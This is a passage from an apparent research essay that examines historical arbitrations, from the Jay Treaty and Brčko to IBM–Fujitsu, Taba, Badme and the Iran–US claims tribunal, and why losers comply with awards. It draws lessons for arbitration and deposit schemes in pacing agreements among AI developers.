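Nearly all the awards in those compliance studies applied a treaty, a contract or a body of law that both sides had accepted before their dispute began. Even in the *Alabama* case, Britain and the United States negotiated three rules on neutrality before they went to Geneva. These awards therefore do not test Carr's claim that a tribunal can do little for rivals who disagree about what the rules should be. Testing it requires interest disputes, or cases in which the arbitrators had so little guidance that they had to write much of the rule themselves. Few such cases exist, but some involved serious disputes.

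### Two commissions under one treaty

The Jay Treaty of 1794 comes close to an experiment, because Britain and the United States set up two commissions at the same time and on nearly the same plan. Each country named two members to each commission, and if those four could not agree on a fifth, they drew lots between two candidates. One commission met in Philadelphia to deal with old debts, and the other in London to deal with seized ships.

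Britain had given up much territory in the peace treaty of 1783 and expected Americans to pay their pre-war debts in return, as World History Encyclopedia's *Jay Treaty* explains. Many did not pay, because several states had blocked creditors from collecting or let debtors pay the state instead. The ships were mostly American merchant vessels the British had seized during their war with France.

The commission on debts had more detailed rules than the commission on ships, so it should have had the easier job if agreed rules were what mattered. Article 6 of the treaty, reprinted in Trans-Lex's *Treaty of Amity Commerce and Navigation*, required the United States to compensate British creditors for losses caused by legal obstacles to collection, but not for losses they would have suffered anyway because the debtor was bankrupt or because they had been slow to claim. Article 7 only required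 the commissioners on ships to decide each case on its merits, according to justice, equity and the law of nations.

Article 6 left the most expensive questions open, and British creditors were claiming more than 5 million pounds in all. The commissioners disagreed about whether an American still owed a debt that he had paid into a state treasury during the war, whether debts had built up interest in the war years, and whether a creditor had to try the new federal courts before asking for compensation. The fifth commissioner, chosen by lot, was a British candidate, so the British had three votes to two. They ruled, for example, that the peace treaty was too plain to need interpreting and that Americans still owed debts that a state had confiscated. The commission could not act unless at least one member from each side was present, so in 1799 the two Americans stopped it by staying away.

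The commission on ships had the same weakness. Its member chosen by lot was an American, the painter John Trumbull, and the majority wanted to reconsider seizures that Britain's highest court for such cases had already upheld. The British members refused to help decide them. But the Lord Chancellor, Britain's most senior judge, said that the commissioners obviously had to be able to decide what fell within their own powers, and the work went on. Britain later suspended the commission because the one in Philadelphia had collapsed. The two governments restarted it in 1802 with the *Convention Regarding Articles 6 and 7 of the Jay Treaty*, under which the United States also paid 600,000 pounds to settle all the debts.

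So the commission with the vaguer instructions finished its work, partly because "the law of nations" had a definite meaning for lawyers dealing with captured ships. Courts had been deciding such cases for generations, and British and American lawyers read the same books about them. The rule on debts was new, and nobody had applied it before. The British government also backed the commission on captured ships when the British commissioners wanted to stop, probably because it was fighting France and did not want the Americans as enemies too. The American government had no comparable reason to let three British votes decide how much it owed.

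The negotiators of the 1802 settlement avoided the question of rules because they only had to agree on a total, not on what each creditor deserved or why.

### Brčko: one arbitrator between two armies

The Dayton Accords of December 1995 ended three and a half years of war in Bosnia by dividing the country into two self-governing "entities". Bosnian Serbs ran Republika Srpska, and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats ran the Federation. The negotiators could not agree on one stretch of the boundary, around the river port of Brčko in the northeast. Before the war, 56 percent of the town's people were Bosniaks and 20 percent were Serbs. Serb forces captured it in 1992 and drove out almost all the non-Serbs. It then became part of the narrow strip that joined the two halves of Republika Srpska. The Federation wanted the same strip for its road and rail links to the rest of Europe.

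Each side indicated at Dayton that it would rather go back to war than give up Brčko, according to OHR's *Award* (1997). (The Office of the High Representative, or OHR, is the international body that oversees the peace and publishes the tribunal's decisions.) After 21 days of talks, with the conference about to end, the parties left the question to three arbitrators.

They agreed on very little else. The arbitrators were to apply "relevant legal and equitable principles", but the agreement neither listed any nor defined the disputed area precisely. Each side named an arbitrator, but the two could not agree on a third, so the president of the International Court of Justice chose Roberts Owen, an American lawyer. The parties had expected their own appointees to be too partisan to join any majority, so they had made the unusual promise that, if there was no majority, the third arbitrator's decision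 alone would bind them both.

Republika Srpska then tried to get out of the arbitration. It stayed away from the first conference and later argued that it had never understood that it might lose the town. In December 1996 it announced its withdrawal, calling the process a "smoke screen" for an unjust decision that Owen had already made. But it attended the hearing in Rome in January, with three American lawyers, and called nine of the 19 witnesses.

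Owen found that neither side had a legal right to Brčko. Republika Srpska could not acquire one by conquest and ethnic cleansing. The Federation did not exist in 1992, so it had no earlier right for a tribunal to restore. Owen therefore turned to equity, which he took to mean fairness and reasonableness in the particular circumstances. The people whom Serb forces had expelled had a strong claim to go home, and the Federation needed a route north. But thousands of Serb refugees from elsewhere had moved into the town, and many would probably flee again if the Federation took over.

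Owen therefore put off the main question. In his award of February 1997, he called for an international supervisor to run the peace programme in Brčko, with power to issue orders that overrode local law. He warned that he would look at how both sides behaved before deciding anything more. A year later he told Republika Srpska that it would have to prove it had changed course.

OHR's *Arbitral Tribunal for Dispute over Inter-Entity Boundary in Brcko Area, Final Award* (1999) explains why Owen thought Republika Srpska had failed. About 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, many of them in houses that belonged to Bosniaks and Croats. Local Serb leaders urged them to stay, and according to one local official only nine had left for the Federation in two years. The Federation had also done too little to help Serbs return to its territory, so Owen did not give it the town either. He turned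 the whole pre-war municipality into a self-governing district that belongs to both entities, but neither may exercise any authority there. The other two arbitrators did not sign the award.

Foreign governments could make the parties accept this. NATO-led troops patrolled the area, and Owen had asked the supervisor to draw up the district's constitution. On the day of the award, the High Representative dismissed the president of Republika Srpska, whom the press had quoted threatening a military response. Owen also kept the power to give the entire district to one entity if the other seriously obstructed the plan. The threat was well chosen because the entity that stood to gain would have willingly helped carry it out.

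The result has lasted. In 2003 the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, reported that expelled residents had returned in large numbers, helped by unusually generous foreign aid. The supervisor suspended his functions in August 2012, but the tribunal kept its jurisdiction, according to OHR's *Brcko Supervision*. When some people claimed that Republika Srpska had violated the award by buying a derelict casino in the district, OHR replied in March 2026, in *Brčko District Supervisor Crishock Insists on Full and Faithful Implementation*, that only the presiding arbitrator and the tribunal could decide whether it had.

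This case would not have troubled Carr much, because the two sides had tested each other's strength for more than three years before they agreed to arbitrate, and Owen had an army to back him. But Carr had doubted that telling an arbitrator to decide fairly could help when the parties had no shared idea of fairness. Owen's parties had none, and he used that instruction to design a local government that has lasted for more than 25 years.

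### IBM against Fujitsu

The arbitrators in the dispute between IBM and Fujitsu had no army to enforce their decisions, and the companies had never litigated the dispute. In the early 1980s IBM had about 70 percent of the market for mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments used. Customers had spent heavily on programs that ran only with IBM's operating system, the software that controls a computer's basic functions. A rival could win those customers only if its machines ran the same programs. Fujitsu, Japan's largest computer maker, began developing compatible mainframes in 1971 and shipped an operating system for them in 1976.

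In October 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its operating-system software. Fujitsu replied that it had designed its own system and had used only IBM material in the public domain, since IBM had not registered copyright in this software before 1978. Nobody knew who would win a lawsuit, because no American court had yet held that copyright covered operating systems, and Japanese law gave software less protection (Stork 1987, *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes*).

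The companies settled in July 1983. Fujitsu paid a lump sum and agreed to pay licence fees, which industry experts put at up to 60 million dollars a year, and IBM dropped its claims. But the settlement did not define which IBM material Fujitsu could use in future or what it would cost. Fujitsu also promised to respect IBM's intellectual property, but the agreement did not say whether American or Japanese law defined it. Stork thinks this vagueness made a breakdown almost certain. The companies did agree that executives from both sides would have sixty days to resolve a dispute before it went to binding arbitration.

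IBM demanded arbitration in July 1985. It chose John Jones, a computer expert and retired railway executive, and Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a law professor at Stanford. The early hearings resembled a trial. Each side brought six to ten lawyers, another 25 to 40 company officers attended, and the arbitrators made little progress. IBM was complaining about hundreds of programs, and the arbitrators decided not to compare them line by line because it would have taken years.

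In February 1987, with some issues resolved, IBM and Fujitsu signed a further document, the Washington Agreement. They still disagreed about what Fujitsu should be allowed to copy, but they agreed to let Jones and Mnookin set the terms of a licence and impose it.

The arbitrators announced their solution that September. Fujitsu could learn what it needed to keep its machines compatible, but only through a "secured facility" in Japan, which Tech Monitor described when it opened:

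1. Fujitsu asked for manuals and source code (the version of a program that people can read), and IBM had to deliver them to the facility.
2. Selected Fujitsu employees, who did no other software development, studied the material inside.
3. They wrote down on survey sheets only the kinds of interface information that the arbitrators allowed, which is what another program needs in order to work with IBM's.
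4. Neutral staff checked the sheets.
5. Fujitsu's programmers received the approved sheets and could use everything on them without any risk of an infringement claim.

IBM could inspect Fujitsu's software in the same way, but said it had no plans to. Either company could face penalties for breaking the rules.

The arbitrators took another fourteen months of secret hearings to set the price. In November 1988 they ordered Fujitsu to pay 237 million dollars at once, plus a yearly fee for access to new software, which Tech Monitor estimated at between 25.7 and 51.3 million dollars for the following year. This brought the total IBM had received from Fujitsu to 833 million dollars. Stork describes the 237 million as an advance payment for using the facility. Tech Monitor treats it as the balance Fujitsu owed for a permanent licence to IBM's existing software, after credits of 33.9 million for earlier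 overpayments and 124.8 million for payments since 1987. Tech Monitor is probably right, since it gives a much fuller breakdown.

Under the order, Fujitsu could inspect software that IBM released before July 1997, and the arbitrators could decide new software disputes between the two companies until 29 November 2002. Much of the arrangement was confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how heavily Fujitsu used the facility in its later years, or whether everything ran to the planned dates. Bühring-Uhle (1991), in *The IBM – Fujitsu Arbitration*, points out that designing a regime for the next decade went far beyond ordinary dispute resolution. He credits the success to the companies moving back and forth between negotiating and asking the arbitrators to decide.

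A court would probably have given one side a victory, but the facility gave each company most of what it cared about. IBM kept its source code away from Fujitsu's programmers and collected a large fee, while Fujitsu could assure its customers that their machines would keep running IBM programs. Mnookin concluded that even in intense conflicts "there are nearly always opportunities to create value," as quoted in Harvard Law School's *Bargain Hunting*.

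Stork was less hopeful that others would follow. Both companies were unusually nervous about going to court. The US Justice Department had only just dropped a thirteen-year antitrust case against IBM, which might not have wanted to drive one of its two main compatible rivals out of business so soon afterwards. IBM also risked having to appear before a Japanese court. And both companies were so big that neither could ruin the other. Most copyright disputes, by contrast, are between companies with no contract, and often between a giant and a small firm with one product. Lotus accused Paperback Software, a much smaller start-up, of copying a spreadsheet program. Paperback proposed arbitration, but Lotus did not accept.

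The rules that Jones and Mnookin wrote also affected companies that had no say in them. The chairman of an American software trade group called it unthinkable that a Japanese company could see IBM's source code while American ones could not. If two leading AI developers made a private deal, all the others could raise the same objection. But the secured facility is a promising model for AI developers. The only proof that a developer kept to a limit might be training records that it would never show a competitor. A neutral team could read those records in a closed room and report only whether the developer kept to the limit.

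### Samsung and InterDigital

In July 2025, arbitration ended a narrower dispute between Samsung and InterDigital, an American company that develops wireless technology and licenses its patents to phone makers. Companies with patents essential to a technical standard usually promise to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which give little guidance on the price. Samsung's licence from InterDigital ran out at the end of 2022. The two companies agreed that Samsung would have a new one and that arbitrators would decide what it cost. ip fray's *Samsung loses arbitration with InterDigital over FRAND royalty amount* (2025) calls this "to some extent an agreement to agree".

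InterDigital's lawyers, Alston & Bird (2025), say the dispute was over how much its patents were worth, and that the hearing lasted ten days. On 28 July 2025 a panel of the International Chamber of Commerce set Samsung's royalties at 1.05 billion dollars for the eight years from 1 January 2023 to the end of 2030, or about 131 million dollars a year. InterDigital (2025) told its investors that the licence covers Samsung's phones and other products but not its televisions and computer monitors, which are under a separate agreement. ip fray reports that Samsung will pay 67 percent more than before, which implies that it used to pay about 79 million dollars a year.

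This was an interest dispute, and the arbitrators decided it without a formula from the parties. Samsung had its new licence for more than two and a half years before anyone knew the price, and the companies could continue doing business in the meantime. Eeva Hakoranta, InterDigital's licensing chief for most of the arbitration, argues in Sisvel's *Busting myths about SEP licence arbitration* (2025) that such procedures can benefit both sides. Her side did well in the arbitration, and Sisvel is itself in the licensing business.

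Samsung could easily afford to lose, because the royalty is less than a thousandth of its annual sales. The arbitrators could also use the old licence and the prices that other phone makers pay to narrow the range of sensible answers. An arbitrator setting next year's limit under a pacing agreement would have no earlier limits to compare it with, and the developers might care far more about the result.

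### Making the arbitrator choose one side's offer

Negotiators often suspect that arbitrators split the difference, which would reward each side for taking an extreme position. Final-offer arbitration is meant to remove that incentive. Each side submits one proposal, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two unchanged. Baseball players and their clubs use it to settle salaries, and several American states have used it for disputes with police officers and firefighters, who are generally not allowed to strike.

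Suppose a police union asks for a 6 percent raise, the city offers 2 percent, and the arbitrator thinks 3.5 percent would be fair. If she could choose any figure, she would order 3.5 percent. Under the final-offer rule she must choose one side's offer, so she picks the city's 2 percent, which is closer to her own figure. The union would have won if it had asked for 4.5 percent.

In reality, neither side knows in advance what she will think is fair. Say that both expect her figure to be about 4 percent, but it could be higher or lower, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. She then has about a two-in-three chance of settling on something between 3 and 5. If each side wants the best result on average, the city should offer 2.75 percent and the union should ask for 5.25. The union cannot improve on this, as its other options show:

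| The union asks for | Its chance of winning | Average raise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 65% | 3.88% |
| 5.25% | 50% | 4.00% |
| 6% | 35% | 3.90% |

The two sides stay 2.5 points apart even when each makes its best offer. If their uncertainty about the arbitrator's figure follows a bell curve, the gap between the best offers is always about two and a half times the standard deviation. If they could predict the figure to within 0.4 points instead of one, the gap would shrink to a single point. So the procedure brings the parties together only as far as they can predict what the arbitrator will consider fair. State laws make that prediction easier by listing what she must consider, such as pay in similar towns, the cost of living and the city's finances.

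The economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom tested how arbitrators behave under this rule, using pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police in the late 1970s. Some cases used the final-offer rule, and in others the arbitrator could order any raise. They found that arbitrators seemed to apply the same idea of a fair raise in both. The unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases, more likely because they asked for less than because the arbitrators were biased. A union that is afraid of losing makes a cautious demand, as in the first row of the table, and wins more often but gets a slightly lower raise on average.

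Bloom later argued, in *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration* (1987), that economists had paid too much attention to arbitrators and not enough to negotiators, including how they decide whether to settle. In laboratory bargaining experiments that Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel published in 1992, people failed to agree at least as often under the final-offer rule as under ordinary arbitration, which is disappointing for the rule's supporters.

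Losing this way can also leave a lot of resentment. Alexandre Mas, in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (2006), compared how New Jersey police worked after winning and after losing in arbitration. In the months after a loss, they made fewer arrests and reported crime was higher, and the effect was greater when the award was further below what the union had asked for. The officers complied with the award but worked less hard, which would have been difficult to challenge in court. A developer that lost an arbitration over safety tests could likewise do the required tests grudgingly.

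The procedure is riskier still for rivals who can walk away. In the earlier example of a disputed prize, A would accept any award that gave it at least 0.45 of the prize, and B would accept any that gave A no more than 0.75. Suppose A's final offer gives A 0.80 and B's gives A 0.40. Whichever offer the arbitrator picks, one side would rather fight than accept it, although both would have obeyed an award of 0.60. Police and cities can accept that risk because state law requires them to obey the result.

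### What took the place of agreed rules

The arbitrators who succeeded had existing rules or practices to work from. The commissioners in London had the law on captured ships, and Owen had the Dayton Accords' provisions on refugees and freedom of movement. Jones and Mnookin used an engineering practice called the "clean room", in which one group studies a rival's product and passes only a specification to the people who build the new one. According to Benson's survey of arbitration research, arbitrators in trade disputes often decide by commercial custom or the rules of a trade association instead of the law of any country. Carr was right that an arbitrator needs some shared material to reason from, but the parties don't have to have agreed on the rule in dispute.

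The parties still had to agree on who would decide, and on what would happen if the arbitrators were deadlocked or one side walked out. The debts commission had the more detailed rule, but it collapsed because two members could stop its work by not attending. The Brčko parties had almost no rule, yet their arbitration survived a boycott, an attempted withdrawal and two arbitrators' refusal to sign, because one arbitrator could decide alone. This suggests that developers who can't settle every term of a pacing agreement in advance should worry more about how to appoint the arbitrators and break a tie than about the missing terms.

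The dispute between IBM and Fujitsu is the best evidence against Carr, because the companies let outsiders write the terms without first testing in court which of them had the stronger position. But both were subject to national laws that could have forced them to pay.

The closest example between states is a dispute over fur seals between the United States and Britain, which handled Canada's foreign affairs. Neither country would have gone to war over it. The seals bred on American islands off Alaska, and the United States wanted to stop Canadians from hunting them in the open sea. The two governments agreed that if the American legal claims failed, the arbitrators would write hunting regulations for both countries. The claims failed, and in 1893 the tribunal banned hunting within sixty miles of the islands and closed the season from May to July. Both countries passed laws to apply these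 rules. The herd kept shrinking, partly because the rules did not bind Japanese hunters, until a treaty in 1911 brought in Japan and Russia.

The evidence lacks a higher-stakes case in which two rivals of similar strength let a tribunal write terms that restricted them both for several years. No foreign troops or national court would enforce those terms, and the side that pulled ahead would have to keep obeying them even when it could gain by stopping. One such case would be stronger evidence against Carr than any number of patent royalty cases. Researchers also need to know about failures, including proposals for such arbitration that one side rejected, but companies rarely publicise them. AI developers could start smaller by signing an agreement that leaves one minor term for a panel to decide, such as how much notice to give each other before a large training run.

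## What makes the losing side carry out an award?

NATO troops backed the award at Brčko, and national courts could have made IBM or Fujitsu pay. Most tribunals that decide cases between governments have no such help, yet losers often obey them. On the bargaining view, losers obey when doing so leaves them better off than refusing. Five things could affect that choice: how much the loser had at stake, whether the two sides had already made peace, who held the land or money when the tribunal ruled, what consequences refusing would bring, and whether any outsider backed the award.

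### When the loser has to leave

Israel captured Egypt's Sinai peninsula in 1967 and agreed in a 1979 peace treaty to return it. It left the rest of Sinai in 1982 but stayed in Taba, a 250-acre strip of beach on the Gulf of Aqaba where Israelis had built a luxury hotel. The two governments disagreed about where the old boundary pillars had stood. Under the treaty, any dispute they could not settle by negotiation would go to conciliation or arbitration, and in September 1986 they chose arbitration. *The Role of Arbitration* explains that the five arbitrators had to choose between the two sides' positions on fourteen pillars. As in final-offer arbitration, they could not draw a compromise line.

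In the spring of 1988, the US State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, proposed giving Egypt sovereignty over Taba and Israel rights of access. Egypt accepted, but Israel did not, according to JTA's *Israel Dispatches Diplomat to Seek Compromise on Taba*. In September the arbitrators ruled by four votes to one that the hotel and its beach were in Egypt, with the Israeli member dissenting.

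Israel took nearly six months to leave Taba. The award had not settled who would own the hotel, how Israelis would visit, or exactly where the last border marker belonged. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that in January 1989 Israel agreed to let Egypt raise its flag there while Israel still occupied the beach. The United States, which gave both countries large amounts of aid, took part in the talks. An American official witnessed the final agreement, according to JTA's *Israeli Panel Approves Settlement Ending Taba Dispute with Egypt*. An Egyptian company reportedly agreed to pay the hotel's owners about 38.7 million dollars, and Israel withdrew on 15 March.

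The Taba case includes a record of what the loser would accept before the award, which most compliance studies lack. Within a year of the award, Israel had agreed to roughly the terms it had turned down from Sofaer, so the award probably changed its behaviour. The beach mattered little to Israel's security, and Egypt was the only Arab state with diplomatic relations with Israel. Experts told the Los Angeles Times, in *Most of Disputed Taba Awarded to Egypt*, that an Israeli attempt to keep the hotel could cause a major crisis with Egypt. The Israeli government could also tell voters that judges had made the decision.

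Egypt might have found losing just as hard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Settlement of border dispute with Israel boosts Egypt's leader* reports that Egyptian officials feared it had been a mistake to turn a minor quarrel into a national cause, because President Hosni Mubarak would suffer if the arbitrators ruled for Israel.

Badme, a small town on the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea, had the opposite result. The two countries fought a war there from 1998 to 2000 that killed an estimated 70,000 to 100,000 people, according to News Ghana's *Ethiopia Demands Immediate Withdrawal of Eritrean Troops from Territory* (2026). In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, they promised to treat a boundary commission's decision as final and binding. The commission awarded Badme to Eritrea in April 2002, but Ethiopia, which had won the war and held the town, refused to leave. The commission never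 put up pillars along the whole border. In November 2006 it published the border's coordinates and gave the two governments a year to place the pillars themselves. They did not, so from November 2007 it treated the border as marked by those coordinates.

Like Israel at Taba, Ethiopia had signed a peace agreement and occupied the land awarded to the other side. But tens of thousands of people had died in the war over Badme, so giving it up would have been much harder to explain at home. Ethiopia also had little to lose by refusing. The Algiers Agreement had already ended the fighting, whereas Israel would have risked damaging a peace that still benefited it. The UN Security Council urged Ethiopia to cooperate but never punished it. The Council did impose sanctions on Eritrea in 2009, over its conduct towards Somalia and Djibouti.

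Ethiopia's new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, unconditionally accepted the unchanged decision in 2018, sixteen years after it was issued. Ethiopia's interests had changed by then. Yeni Akit's *Eritre-Etiyopya arasında yaşanan akılalmaz olay* describes how the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a party from the region around Badme, had lost control of the government. Abiy and Eritrea's president both saw it as an opponent. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates supported the reconciliation, and the Emirates announced 3 billion dollars in aid and investment for Ethiopia.

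Even then, the two governments did not mark the border on the ground. Gedamu, in *Ethiopia and Eritrea Are On Edge Again*, calls their peace a short-lived marriage of convenience. Eritrean troops fought alongside Ethiopia's army against the TPLF from 2020 to 2022 and took Badme during that war, eighteen years after the commission had awarded the town to Eritrea.

The two countries are now close to another war. Ethiopia closed its embassy in Eritrea on 1 October 2026, and Eritrea cut diplomatic ties the same day, according to The Rio Times' *Why Ethiopia and Eritrea Are Near War in 2026* (2026). Eritrean troops left Badme in mid-October and returned in mid-November. On 26 November Ethiopian forces captured a nearby village, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopian Army Gains Ground Near Eritrea* (2026). Arab News' *Fears of an Ethiopian-Eritrean clash after renewed border tensions* (2026) reports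 that Ethiopian forces were still advancing towards the border at the start of December, although Abiy told parliament that he did not intend to invade.

Ethiopia and Eritrea now quarrel mainly over Ethiopia's access to the Red Sea, rather than over Badme. Ethiopia has no coast and is interested in the Eritrean port of Assab. It also accuses Eritrea of arming rebels, which Eritrea denies. Prompt compliance in 2002 might have built some trust between the two governments, but it would not have given Ethiopia a port. In Morgenthau's terms, the commission decided the dispute about the border but did not address the wider tension.

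### When the winner already holds the land

Argentina refused to carry out a 1977 award that gave Chile three small islands, even though Chile already occupied them. A loser that doesn't occupy the land can comply by doing nothing, which should be easier than withdrawing. Both countries claimed the islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, which lie at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. Whoever owned them could also claim a large area of the sea. In 1971 the two governments sent the dispute to five judges from the International Court of Justice, who sat as arbitrators, with the British Crown as the formal author of the award.

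Argentina declared the award void in January 1978. Its military government prepared to invade that December and called off the attack at the last moment, when Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy. Chile accepted the terms the Pope proposed in 1980, but Argentina's generals did not. They fell from power after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. The elected government that followed put a settlement to a referendum. Voters approved it by a large majority, and Argentina signed a treaty with Chile in 1984. Chile kept the islands, and Argentina got most of the disputed sea.

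Argentina gained by refusing the award, because the treaty gave it more of the sea than it could have claimed under the award. A mediator could trade islands for water, while the arbitrators had to apply the law to an old boundary treaty. Siniver argues that governments often weaken arbitration in this way, by not letting the tribunal decide on the basis of fairness. Argentina gave legal reasons for refusing, but E-International Relations reports Siniver's view that its real reasons were domestic and foreign policy. Britain could do little to support the award, because it had its own dispute with Argentina over the Falklands.

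Chile and Argentina used arbitration again in the 1990s for Laguna del Desierto, a remote area in the southern Andes. In 1994 the tribunal gave almost all of it to Argentina. Chile asked the tribunal to revise the award, lost again, and complied. By then both countries were democracies with a peace treaty to protect, but the land was also less important than the Beagle islands, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

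The 1899 award on the border of British Guiana also left the land with the side that held it. Venezuela respected the award for more than sixty years, and Guyana and Venezuela now disagree about why. Guyana's counsel told the International Court of Justice that Venezuelan officials had celebrated winning the mouth of the Orinoco. The officials also turned down changes to the line that could have helped Venezuela, according to *‘Venezuela accepted 1899 Award for over 60 years’* from Guyana's Department of Public Information. Venezuela says it was too weak to defy Britain. Both explanations could be true, because a government may be pleased with part of an award and afraid to contest the rest.

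The timing of Venezuela's rejection suggests that power mattered. Mallet-Prevost's memorandum about the alleged political deal appeared in 1949, but Venezuela did not declare the award void until 1962, when Britain was preparing to leave and a much weaker state was about to inherit the border. According to Orinoco Tribune, Venezuela says it also needed evidence from British archives, which Britain had only partly opened. A bargaining theorist would say that Venezuela stopped accepting the award once fighting over it became less dangerous. But Venezuela has not tried to conquer the territory since then, so it still seems to prefer protest to war.

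The stakes rose when ExxonMobil found oil off the coast of Guyana. The Court has made three more rulings since it accepted jurisdiction in 2020:

- In April 2023 it rejected Venezuela's objection that the case could not go ahead without Britain.
- In December 2023 it ordered Venezuela not to change the situation in the territory, which Guyana governs. Two days later Venezuela held a referendum in which, by the official count, voters rejected the Court's jurisdiction.
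- In May 2025 it ordered Venezuela not to hold elections for the territory. Venezuela elected a governor for it later that month anyway.

The final hearings ended on 11 May 2026 (Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026)), and the Court had not given its judgment by early December. In September Guyana's president, Irfaan Ali, called on Venezuela to obey the coming judgment (La Verdad's *Guyana exhorta a Venezuela a cumplir el próximo fallo de la CIJ* (2026)). If Guyana wins, Venezuela can comply by leaving things as they are. It could also reject the judgment without sending troops and keep its claim alive for decades. The United States could penalize Venezuela for defying the Court, but Homeland Security News Wire points out that it has moved closer to both governments, which makes its position hard to judge.

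### Paying awards from money set aside in advance

Iran and the United States had even less reason to trust each other in 1981. Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian money. They would not negotiate face to face, so Algeria acted as go-between and published the terms in its *General Declaration* (1981). Iran would release the hostages, and the United States would release Iran's money and end American lawsuits against Iran. A new tribunal in The Hague would decide those claims instead. The declaration describes these commitments as interdependent.

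Part of the frozen money stayed behind to pay any awards against Iran. Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) sets out how this security account worked:

1. In August 1981 the United States transferred about 2 billion dollars of Iranian money to a bank in the Netherlands. The bank put 1 billion into the account and sent the rest to Iran.
2. When an American claimant won an award, the account paid it. Iran did not have to approve the payment.
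3. If the balance fell below 500 million dollars, Iran had to top it up.
4. After Iran had satisfied every award, it would get back whatever was left.

Americans won more than $2.5 billion in awards, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*. One of the tribunal's Iranian members wrote in 2000 that the account had promptly paid every award against Iran. The account also funded a lump-sum settlement in 1990 of claims worth less than $250,000 each. Successful claimants under that settlement received all of their principal and about a third of the interest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*.

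Iran was less reliable when it had to act by topping up the account. It did so for years, but in November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to about 254 million dollars, and Iran refused to add more. It argued that the remaining money would cover all the pending claims. In December 2000 the tribunal held that Iran had been in breach for eight years, but did not order it to pay, saying it expected Iran to comply. Iran did pledge to add money if the account ever ran short.

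Iranian winners had a harder time collecting because the United States had made no deposit of its own. In an opinion for a US appeals court, Judge Lumbard recounts that the tribunal ordered Avco, an American company, to pay two Iranian state companies $3.5 million. The court refused to enforce the award because Avco had not had a proper chance to present its case, which is a ground for refusal under the New York Convention. Quimbee's *Islamic Republic of Iran v. The United States of America* explains that Iran then went back to the tribunal to claim the money from the US government, and won in 1998.

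The United States has paid Iran large sums to settle cases. In 1996 it agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of people killed when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. In 2016 it returned $400 million from a trust fund and added about $1.3 billion in interest. The State Department said it was avoiding the risk of a larger award, in a statement quoted by The Jewish Press (2016).

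Compliance with a smaller award is harder to confirm. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about 29 million dollars and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. According to Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*, it is unclear whether the United States has complied. However, Iran's state news agency reported a payment of 43 million (Hiyaw's *US Deposits 43 Million Compensation in Iran's Account*).

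The security account shows the effect of a deposit, as distinct from goodwill, better than any other case here because the parties, tribunal and treaty stayed the same throughout. Awards that the account could cover were paid, even while Iran and the United States were attacking each other's ships and oil platforms in the late 1980s. Promises that still depended on the losing government were only sometimes kept. A comparable scheme worked for Iraq, which had not agreed to arbitrate. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue to compensate victims of its invasion of Kuwait. The UN Compensation Commission reports that it awarded 52.4 billion dollars and that nearly all of this reached the claimants' governments.

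Such schemes have two limits. First, most rivals would have to hand over their own funds, whereas Iran's were already frozen and the Security Council could control Iraq's oil sales. Iran complained that nobody had ever required such a guarantee from a state in international litigation. Second, the money can only pay debts. A bank could compensate American companies without Iran's help, but it could not have removed Ethiopian troops from Badme.

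A deposit can also deter defiance if the loser forfeits it by disobeying. In the earlier example of a disputed prize, a deposit worth 0.10 of the prize would have been enough to hold A to its award after it grew stronger. More generally, if A has deposited dA and B has deposited dB, the award holds when

p − cA − dA ≤ x ≤ p + cB + dB

The deposits widen the range of acceptable awards by their combined value. With the original numbers, deposits of 0.10 each would widen it from 0.45–0.75 to 0.35–0.85.

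AI developers could use this method to support a pacing agreement. Each could deposit money or shares with a bank, which would give them to the other members if an arbitrator found that the developer had ignored an award. A deposit of 100 million dollars would not stop a developer that stood to gain 2 billion, after its other losses, from breaking the limit. Members would also need to increase their deposits as the value of a lead grew. Iran's refusal to top up the account shows why they should not rely on voluntary payments, so they could agree that the bank would take a fixed share of each member's revenue until that member's deposit was large enough.

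### Which conditions make the difference

The land cases and the security account differ on most of the five points.

| Award | What the loser had to do | Earlier peace | Cost of refusing | Outside support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taba, 1988 | Leave a beach resort | Treaty of 1979 | A crisis with Egypt | United States | Obeyed in six months |
| Badme, 2002 | Leave a town it had fought for | Agreement of 2000 | Low | United Nations, without penalties | Refused until 2018, border never marked on the ground |
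| Beagle Channel, 1977 | Drop its claim to islands and sea | No recent settlement | Continued conflict with Chile | Britain, with little influence | Refused, then a new deal in 1984 |
| British Guiana, 1899 | Drop its claim to land Britain held | Treaty to arbitrate, 1897 | Conflict with Britain | United States had urged arbitration | Obeyed until 1962 |
| Awards against Iran, from 1981 | Let a bank pay claimants | Hostage deal of 1981 | Hard to refuse while the account had money | Algeria and a Dutch bank | Paid |

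Latin American governments have an unusually strong tradition of shared law, including respect for former colonial borders and the peaceful settlement of disputes. *Compliance and non-compliance with international norms in territorial disputes* (2004) finds that they took about 22 territorial disputes to arbitration from the late nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, more than governments in any other region. They complied in only ten or eleven, or about half. Posner and Yoo found 94 percent compliance among arbitrations with a known outcome, though their cases included many claims for money. Shared legal values may help governments agree to arbitrate, but they were evidently not enough to make losers give up land.

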